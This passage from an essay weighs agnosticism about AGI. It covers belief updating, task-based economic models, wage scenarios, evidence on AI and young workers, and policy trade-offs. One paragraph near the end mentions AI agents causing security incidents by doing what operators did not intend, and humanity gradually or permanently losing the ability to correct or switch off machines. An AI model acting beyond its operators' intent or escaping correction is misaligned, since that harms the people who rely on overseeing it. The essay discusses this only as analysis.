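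AGI offers no such repeated trials, because whether it arrives by 2040 will be settled only once. Treating each year as a separate trial brings back the question of which years to count. Walley's formula therefore can't give an agnostic her range of probabilities, but it does show that she can begin in complete ignorance and still learn, provided she limits how strongly her starting opinions can resist new evidence.

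For a single event, the agnostic has to judge how strongly each finding favours one answer. Suppose her credence in AGI by 2040 ranges from 0.05 to 0.6, and she learns something that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by then. Her range becomes 0.14 to 0.82. This is wider than before, but she has still learned something, because she can no longer agree with someone whose credence is 0.05. Four independent findings of that strength would move the original range to between 0.81 and 0.99, and she would have to admit that she was no longer agnostic. A single finding that is three times as likely if AGI will not arrive by then would move the original range to between 0.02 and 0.33.

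METR's November report is a good test of this. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to produce it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have merely found what they were looking for. The report is also newer than the estimates of feedback discussed in the previous section, and points to a stronger effect of AI on AI research.

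On the other hand, METR's estimate of the speed of progress ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and METR measures progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it would help competitors. Mother Jones reports that even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and finds the situation alarming, said the debate needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

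An agnostic should raise her probability range for AGI by 2040 somewhat because of this report, and a lower bound of 0.05 now looks too low. She should raise the range further if Anthropic releases the missing data and it supports METR, or if outside researchers find a similar acceleration at another company. A system that learned an unfamiliar job and still did it well months later would be stronger evidence than either, because it would demonstrate an ability to learn rather than faster research.

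She should lower her range if systems keep improving on tests while the length of real work they can finish hardly changes, which would widen Naam's gap further. AGI by 2040 would also be less likely if several more generations of models still couldn't retain what they learned on the job.

She can check the AI Futures Project's forecast sooner. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, she should trust the models behind that forecast much less, though she would learn less about 2040. The forecast is conditional on companies and governments not deliberately slowing development, so if they do, she will learn very little from its failure.

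## Social effects that depend on AGI and effects that do not

An agnostic about AGI may wait years for evidence that settles the question, but employers and governments can't put off their decisions that long. Many effects of AI don't depend on the answer. If software takes over most translation, translators will lose work whether or not the same software could learn nursing. A fall in wages across every occupation may require AGI, though, and some of the most extreme predictions require a singularity.

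We can test whether an effect depends on AGI by supposing that AI systems never acquire some large part of human ability, such as learning an unfamiliar job, and asking whether the effect could still happen. A particular kind of work could usually still disappear, and assuming otherwise would repeat the AI fallacy.

### The task model

Economists who study automation often treat an economy as a long list of tasks. Each task accounts for some share of the cost of everything the economy produces, and firms give it to people or machines, whichever are cheaper. When AI makes a task cheaper, the gain to the economy depends on the task's share. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5% of all costs and software cuts its cost by 20%. The economy can then produce the same output for 1% less. In general,

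productivity gain ≈ share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving.

This is a version of a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used it to estimate how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. He began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within the decade, a figure from research on computer vision, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writing and customer support suggested that AI reduced labour costs by about 27%, but labour is only a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the overall saving on them is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the ten years. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments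 had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The 20% figure for the share of affected tasks now looks too low. It dates from the time of GPT-4, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites later research in which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. The 23% figure is also weak, because the cost of using a vision system in 2023 is a poor guide to the cost of using a language model now. But nobody has a good replacement for either figure.

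Evidence about the cost saving is more mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists controlled experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but also a field study in which experienced programmers were 19% slower. Its main estimate, from a company unusually keen on AI, is that programmers completed 1.46 times as many code changes. That would mean each change takes about 32% less of a programmer's time, which is not far from Acemoglu's 27%.

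Even much more generous assumptions imply a good decade of growth rather than an economic revolution. If AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 25% on each, the gain would be 5% over ten years, or about half a percentage point a year. That would be seven or eight times Acemoglu's estimate, but it would not be unprecedented.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it, especially by speeding up research. It argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make discoveries by spending money on computing. The omission is serious because cheaper bookkeeping raises output once, whereas faster research can raise it every year. Speeding up research wouldn't require AGI, since narrow systems such as AlphaFold already help biologists.

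### Most tasks and all tasks

Multiplying the share by the saving works well only for small changes. If the cost of every task halved, the formula would give a gain of 50%, but the same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100%. The formula becomes even less useful as automation nears completion.

Suppose a planning application takes 100 hours of human work, and AI makes some of that work instantaneous.

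| Share that becomes instantaneous | Hours of human work left | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 times |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from human work |

The first row uses the same arithmetic that Thorstad used for bottlenecks. Automating the next nine percentage points multiplies the speed by ten again, so the last few tasks matter as much as all the earlier ones. This also makes forecasts very sensitive to small errors. If AI does 97% of the work instead of an expected 99%, the maximum speed-up falls from 100 times to 33 times. These figures are upper limits because they assume AI does its share instantly. If AI did 90% of the work ten times faster instead, the whole application would go only 5.3 times as fast.

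At 100% automation, output no longer depends on the number of workers. A country with 99% automation that wants to process twice as many planning applications eventually needs twice as many planners to do the remaining 1% of the work. With full automation, it can build more machines instead, and those machines can help build others. Energy, land and raw materials still limit growth.

A firm can sometimes reach 100% automation without AGI because it can drop whatever its machines can't do. A shop can sell groceries without a cashier's friendly greeting, but a hospital can't drop the difficult part of surgery. New tasks also keep appearing as people invent products and governments pass laws. To automate the whole economy and keep it automated, developers would need AGI, which could learn whatever tasks came up next, and capable robots for physical work.

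### Wages with and without full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how this would affect wages. They arrange tasks by complexity, and machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, machines never catch up and wages can keep rising forever. In the AGI scenarios, human tasks have a maximum complexity. Machines reach it after about twenty years in one version and five in another, and wages collapse.

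To see why, suppose a simplified economy spends equally on every task, and one machine does as much as one worker on any task a machine can do. The table gives the wage for different numbers of machines. A wage of 1 is what a worker produces when machines can do every task, which is also what a machine then earns for its owner.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Wage with 16 | Wage with 160 |
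|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 19.1 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 13.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With four machines per worker, automation pushes people into fewer and fewer tasks, and the wage reaches its minimum when machines can do 80% of all tasks. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages can fall well before full automation if firms automate tasks faster than they build machines. But if the number of machines per worker rises from 4 to 16 as automation goes from 50% to 80% of tasks, the wage rises from 2 to 3. The extra machines make the human tasks more valuable because the economy needs both kinds of task.

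But more machines don't help workers once machines can do everything. In the last column, output per worker rises from 133 to 161 as automation goes from 90% to 100%. The wage falls from 13.3 to 1, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to use a machine instead.

Korinek and Suh also consider what happens if AI automates technological progress itself. Workers and machines may then both become more productive, so wages can recover. Scarce resources that nobody can reproduce, such as land or minerals, could instead make the fall in wages worse. Someone who expects AGI but doubts that AI will speed up research much therefore has less reason to expect wages to recover.

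The model is only about what people can earn by working. They need not be poor, because they could also own shares in the machines, or governments could tax the owners and pay everyone an income.

### Work that might remain for people

Daniel Susskind expects some paid work to remain even if machines can do every economically useful task more productively than people. He gives three reasons.

One is comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day a machine can draft 100 contracts or give 4 haircuts, while a person can draft 1 contract or give 2 haircuts. The machine is faster at both. But in the time a machine takes to give one haircut, it could draft 25 contracts, while a person could draft only half a contract in the time they take to give one. If there aren't enough machines to do everything, it is more efficient for people to cut hair.

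This guarantees that people have something useful to do, but not that it will pay. If companies can build as many machines as they like and each costs $2 a day to use, a haircut will cost 50 cents and a person who gives two will earn $1. Susskind concedes the same point, and in some of his models workers move into a shrinking set of tasks and their wages fall to zero.

People may also prefer that a human does the work. After Deep Blue beat him, Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still watch human chess. It has since become extremely popular, even though people know that computers play better. People also pay more for handmade furniture, and someone who is dying may want a companion who feels sympathy and doesn't merely recognise distress. If McClelland is right that nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious, the preference for a human companion may persist even if AI improves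 greatly. But Susskind warns that tastes can change. A patient who prefers a human doctor may reconsider if a machine is much less likely to miss a tumour.

Finally, people may believe that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon. Some believe this because they expect humans to decide better, and sufficiently good machines would remove that reason. Others believe that only a human can properly be responsible for such decisions, and their objection would remain however good machines became.

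Preferences and moral beliefs protect wages better than comparative advantage does, because a machine can't provide a human judge at any price. In effect, they keep the economy from reaching the bottom row of the wage table. But how much they help depends on how much people spend on human-made goods and services. Very few of the millions of people who play chess make a living from it. If human-made goods and services took up a tenth of all spending, many people could still earn good wages, but far fewer could if the share were a hundredth.

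### The missing young workers

So far, the best evidence of job loss concerns young people in particular occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, an American payroll company, for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divide occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compare employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

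Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

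There is no sign of general job loss. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The losses among young workers occur mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and young workers' employment hasn't fallen in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Remote work, rather than AI, may have caused the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners remotely, so they may prefer experienced staff. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When Lambert and Schindler tested each factor separately,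 a large increase in AI exposure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires, and exposure to remote work predicted a similar fall. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who says that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. It also reports an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that linked the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, not AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations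 suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. In a sample of firms with records going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for remote work reduced the gap only to 15.2 points, while controlling for education reduced it to 9.1. Controlling for education, remote work and interest rates together reduced it to 8.0 points, a gap that could be due to chance.

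The result for education is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for some reason other than AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people get from textbooks, so education may explain much of why AI affects some occupations more than others. In that case, controlling for education also removes much of the effect of AI.

The two studies measure slightly different things. Lambert and Schindler look at the junior share of hiring up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in work up to the middle of 2026. Remote work might have started the decline and AI might have prolonged it. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the two causes are more closely connected, because remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could more easily take over.

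Evidence about graduates in general gives even less reason to blame AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. It also found that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that recent graduates' position relative to other workers had been worsening for years before firms widely used generative AI. These findings make it unlikely that AI is the main cause of graduate unemployment, but they could easily miss its effect on a few occupations, such as software development.

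Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they acknowledge that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. It seems reasonable to put the probability that AI explains a substantial part of the gap at around one half. Researchers can improve on that estimate by comparing firms, occupations and dates, without first deciding whether AGI is coming.

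### More code than software

AI's effects on work are easier to see at software companies, because they keep detailed records. A study by He and colleagues looks at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The officer measured productivity by the number of pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in the company's code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

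The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Their main estimate was that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

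The typical pull request got larger, so the extra changes weren't just the same work split into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is reassuring, though they might not reverse code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Using AI raised output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance.

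He and his colleagues treat the company as an upper bound, because it paid for as much AI as its developers wanted. Its monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people want. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). One possible explanation is that coding is only part of the work of releasing software. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30% if coding had been a little over a third of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and persuading colleagues to approve it. Downloads may also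 be limited by the time users have for new programs.

Many firms don't use AI at all, which also limits its effect on the economy. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about their AI use, and Employ America reports that only 3.7% said they used it in September 2023. By August 2026, the figure was 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so the earliest and latest figures aren't strictly comparable. The rise from 18% to 22% is better evidence of real growth because businesses were asked the same question throughout that period. However, the figures count a business that uses AI to write an occasional email the same as one that has automated half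 its office.

Adoption depends at least as much on prices, regulation, habits and the quality of particular products as on whether a laboratory has built AGI, so a sceptic about AGI could expect this figure to reach 80% and an enthusiast could expect it to stall for years.

### Persuasion, power and control

AI can also affect politics without doing anyone's job. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

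Persuasion is a task, so a narrow system could do it well. A political campaign could use such a system to hold millions of conversations at once, which no team of canvassers could manage. The effect on an election is less certain, because voters, unlike participants in an experiment, haven't agreed to pay attention and can end the conversation, and because rival campaigns may use the same technology. These uncertainties are about how people behave rather than about AGI.

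Concentration of power is harder to classify. A government needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and some of them may refuse to carry out its orders. Systems that read messages or recognise faces can already replace some of these people without being general. But as long as the government depends on people for most other work, those people keep some power to resist. AGI with capable robots could remove that dependence.

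Ownership raises a similar problem. In the simplified economy with 160 machines per worker, wages make up 10% of all income when machines can do 90% of tasks, but less than 1% when they can do everything. Nearly all the rest goes to the machines' owners. A whole population could own the machines through a public fund, so the owners need not be a small group. A singularity might concentrate power further if one company or country got far ahead before others could respond.

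People use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. AI agents caused security incidents in 2026, and the damage didn't depend on whether anyone counted the agents as AGI. A system can cause such an incident if it has enough skill and access to do something its operators didn't intend.

The greatest fear is that humanity will permanently lose the ability to correct or switch off its machines. Many arguments for this fear start from superintelligence, so they need something like an intelligence explosion. But people might also lose control gradually, by handing power grids, banks and courts over to machines one at a time until nobody was left who could run them. No single system would have to be superintelligent, or perhaps even an AGI. People would also have more chances to notice the danger and respond, so a permanent loss of control seems less likely this way, though still possible.

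| Effect | What it requires | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss in particular occupations | Task automation only | Whether AI or remote work explains recent losses among young workers |
| Large-scale persuasion | Task automation only | How far results from experiments carry over to elections |
| Concentration of power | Task automation for some of it; AGI and robots for a government or owner that hardly needs workers | Whether partial automation is enough to prevent effective resistance |
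| Collapse of wages in general | AGI and robots, in most scenarios | Whether wages could collapse earlier, and whether a demand for human work would prevent it |
| Loss of human control | Capable agents for single incidents; usually a singularity for a sudden and permanent loss | Whether AGI, or gradual dependence on narrower systems, could lead to a permanent loss |

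## How each attitude changes research priorities and policy

Sceptics and agnostics can both want governments to deal with the AI that already exists, but they are more likely to disagree about whether anyone should also prepare for AGI. Some critics object to such preparation without asking how likely AGI is, because they think talk of AGI distracts people from the harm AI is doing now.

### The distraction argument

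Acemoglu argued in a 2021 article for the *Washington Post* that people should recognise the harm AI was already doing, including job losses and state surveillance, and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called concern about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it drew attention away from more immediate threats. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, holds that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on unlikely futures.

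Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, replied to Acemoglu in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He complains that the article's only argument against future danger from AI is that AI is dangerous now. Nobody, he says, dismisses warnings that climate change will cause famine in 2100 because it is already making hurricanes and wildfires worse.

Alexander is right about the logic. Governments would probably use AI for surveillance whether or not a future superintelligence would be dangerous, so the surveillance is not evidence for or against that danger.

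But Acemoglu may have meant that superintelligence deserves less attention, not that it would be harmless. A hospital with one ambulance can send it to someone who is bleeding without denying that someone else may have a heart attack next year. On this reading, the argument needs two premises: that talk of AGI takes attention that present harms would otherwise get, and that present harms deserve that attention more.

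The second premise depends partly on how likely AGI is. Nordmann assumes that the future in question is unlikely, so a sceptic can use his argument but an agnostic can't. Dennett's argument depends on urgency instead, and an agnostic might accept it for problems that can safely wait until AGI is closer. She should reject it for measures that take many years to prepare, such as a new way of supporting people who can no longer earn a living.

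The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is more concerned with how companies and governments use the promise of AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything seems to justify any expense or harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed data centres' effect on the climate, arguing that people were failing to solve climate change anyway and AGI had a better chance. The institute also thinks the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse not to act on present systems, and that warnings of extinction help the companies by making their products seem powerful.

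Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give a more alarming example in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This was one person's remark, and Farrell and Shalizi say the cuts had many causes. But a government can't easily rebuild a department of experts, so anyone who was merely agnostic about whether AGI would arrive in 2026 would have wanted to know what would happen if it came later.

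### Does one worry crowd out another?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi partly tested whether attention to AGI reduces attention to present harms. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments that showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different accounts of the risks of AI. Accounts of existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

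Hoes doesn't seem to have hoped for this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that she announced it in a post that called existential risk "sci-fi doom". In a University of Zurich statement, she says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments provide little evidence about institutions. A person can read about extinction and still worry about losing her job, but a parliamentary committee with time for only ten hearings a year must drop one topic to add another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans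 for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Campaigners have a different reason to talk about present harms. When *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If that is typical, talk of extinction is unlikely to push jobs out of public debate, but a campaign that leads with extinction may win fewer supporters than it could.

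The fullest examination of the argument as it applies to institutions is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025). They consider four effects that critics blame on talk of existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, company publicity about the future, and laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. As for laws, California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

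A paper co-written by Risto Uuk concludes that the distraction argument, which says that concern about existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms, is largely unsupported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and much of the paper's evidence consists of individual cases. The California bills show that politicians can work on both kinds of risk, but not how many more laws about present harms the state would have passed if nobody had spent months arguing over the bill that the governor vetoed.

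Some research addresses both the present harms of AI and the risks of AGI. Alexander's example is interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, which might help researchers learn both why a program denies someone parole and whether an AGI is hiding its real goals. In other cases, people have to choose between the two aims. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased text from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about extinction.

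Researchers could use budgets to measure whether work on AGI crowds out work on present harms in institutions. For example, they could measure how much a foundation's giving to work on discrimination changed after it started a programme on AGI, and compare that with the change over the same period at similar foundations that never started one. We have fairly good evidence that worrying about AGI doesn't make individuals care less about present harms, but without such budget studies we have very little evidence either way about foundations and governments.

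### Large models as social technologies

Researchers can study many of AI's effects on society without taking a position on AGI. Müller says his discussion of privacy, manipulation and bias would apply equally well if AI were merely "the current face of automation". Two recent programmes go further and offer a general account of what kind of technology AI is.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know and want, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without hearing about it. The summary is useful because it leaves out nearly all the detail. A large model does something similar for text and images. On this view, a person who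 asks a chatbot to write a job application is indirectly using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

Comparing large models with earlier technologies suggests questions that social scientists already know how to investigate. Large models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, so they might make culture more uniform. Writers and the companies that distribute their work have always had conflicting interests, and a few companies that own large models may now be able to take most of the profit. People also created institutions to control the effects of earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

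In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi apply this approach to bureaucracy. They start with a dispute in nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into the bad to sell the mixture at the higher grade. Farmers thought the owners were robbing them, but had trouble explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over AI systems' categories, which are even harder to describe.

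They make fairly specific suggestions about where AI will help. The branches of the US armed forces use such different terms that the Pentagon has a programme to standardise them. Language models should be very good at translating between the branches' terms, though a smooth translation may hide real differences in how the branches work. Models should be much worse at reading thousands of public comments on a proposed rule and noticing the one that raises a problem nobody had thought of. Researchers can test both suggestions now, and an enthusiast about AGI could help them.

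In their 2025 paper, Farrell and his co-authors accept that AGI is possible in principle but deny that scaling up large models will produce it. Farrell and Shalizi say they aren't trying to predict the future, but they also claim that no plausible AGI descended from current technology could replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise. Only one of their two main arguments for this claim requires scepticism.

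One argument for keeping human officials is that governments have conflicting goals. In the Second World War, the American board in charge of production had to weigh the army's needs against those of civilians, and no calculation, even by a far more capable machine, could determine how much of one was worth how much of the other. But human officials made the choice anyway, and an AGI could too. The argument shows that automation wouldn't remove politics from government, but not that governments would still need human officials.

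They also argue that statistical models do well in common situations at the expense of rare ones, and that forms of AI not yet invented will do the same. But an AGI would, by definition, deal with unfamiliar situations as well as people do. The argument is therefore a prediction that no statistical model will ever be an AGI, which is a sceptical claim that needs its own evidence.

If AGI came, this research programme would probably miss the effects of systems that no longer had people on both sides. It could explain how an agency's staff use a model to outwit their superiors, but it would be less useful for understanding an agency with no staff. It wouldn't miss large changes altogether. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell takes up Shalizi's suggestion that the singularity has already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. "Singularity" here means a long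 social upheaval without an intelligence explosion.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose doubts about AI risk probabilities came up earlier, set out the other programme in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its effects on the economy will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

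Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow because a new method changes little until someone turns it into a product, people and firms start using it, and organisations change to get the benefit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around it. A program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

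Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the ability to take a shock without lasting damage. Policies to build it include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory accident reporting, more technical expertise in government, and better AI tools for people who defend computer networks. They call most of these policies "no regret" because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience is meant for slow and diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

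Agnostics and sceptics can both support all the no-regret policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour some policies that would help with normal AI and might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging companies to release open models, which anyone can download and run. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning licences and bans that keep powerful AI in a few hands. Nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, but they think it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

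These choices do require something close to scepticism about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest pursuing the riskier policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for a policy that a government can reverse, such as having several competing regulators. But once a company has published a model, nobody can take back the copies. An agnostic therefore has reason to be more careful about open models than about the other policies in the group.

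The prediction of slow effects is less sceptical than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan, in an interview, described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, which would seem to require something very like human thinking. This is a fair complaint about the word "normal". It also suggests that someone could be agnostic about AGI and still accept most of the prediction, which is mainly that the effects won't be sudden.

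*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could have gradual effects at first without being like earlier technologies. AGI would be a good reason to think AI is different. Electrification was slow because people had to redesign factories and learn new ways of working, but an AGI could do much of the redesigning itself, and a new firm could use it without having to retrain staff. Drug trials, building work and changes in the law would still take time. If AGI came, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be wrong about how fast some office work could change, but closer to right about hospitals.

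Slow adoption also gives little protection against criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Attackers don't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits, so the danger depends on whether new abilities help them more than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software for finding security flaws has long been far better at some of this work than any unaided person, and that defenders came to rely on it even though attackers could use it too. They would rather spend money protecting schools, hospitals and power grids than restrict models, because they think the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

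That argument is reasonable as a guide to spending a limited budget, but it doesn't count against regulating present uses of AI. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new work, the case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws about misinformation, deepfakes or the environmental effects of existing AI.

### An illustrative decision

People with different attitudes to AGI can agree on no-regret policies, which are worthwhile whether or not AGI arrives, but they find it harder to agree on preparations that would be wasted if it never came. Suppose a government has to choose between preparing only for task automation and preparing for both task automation and AGI. The costs in this example are invented, and include both the preparations and any damage that follows.

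| | Cost without AGI | Cost with AGI | Expected cost at a credence of 0.02 | At 0.05 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for task automation | 10 | 100 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 64.0 |
| Prepare for both | 14 | 50 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 35.6 |

Preparing for both costs 4 more if AGI doesn't come and 50 less if it does. If p is the credence in AGI, preparing for both has the lower expected cost when 50p > 4(1 − p), that is, when p > 4/54, or about 7.4%.

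A sceptic with a credence of 0.02 should prepare only for task automation, while a forecaster at 0.325 should prepare for AGI as well. An agnostic whose credence ranges from 0.05 to 0.6 can't decide from her credences alone, because the range includes values on both sides of the threshold. If she does nothing about AGI, she is in effect choosing to prepare only for task automation.

The agnostic needs a further rule, and one candidate is least regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. If the government prepares only for task automation and AGI arrives, its regret is 50. If it prepares for both and AGI doesn't arrive, its regret is 4. Under this rule, the agnostic should prepare for both.

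The sceptic has no reason to follow this rule, because it ignores probabilities and she thinks she has a good estimate. The agnostic uses it only because her evidence doesn't support a single probability, and she may not need it for long. One finding like the one that earlier raised her range to between 14% and 82% would put the whole range above 7.4%, and she would then prepare for both without any special rule.

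Attitudes also affect how much research into whether AGI is coming is worth. If a perfect study could settle the question, the government could always choose the cheaper option and pay 10 or 50. At a credence of 0.02, this would save 1 on average, because the government would avoid a loss of 50 one time in fifty. At 0.6 it would save 1.6, because the government would avoid spending an unnecessary 4 two times in five. At the threshold where the government's decision would change, it would save about 3.7. These figures are upper limits, because no real study is perfect. Information is worth most to people whose credences are near their own threshold.

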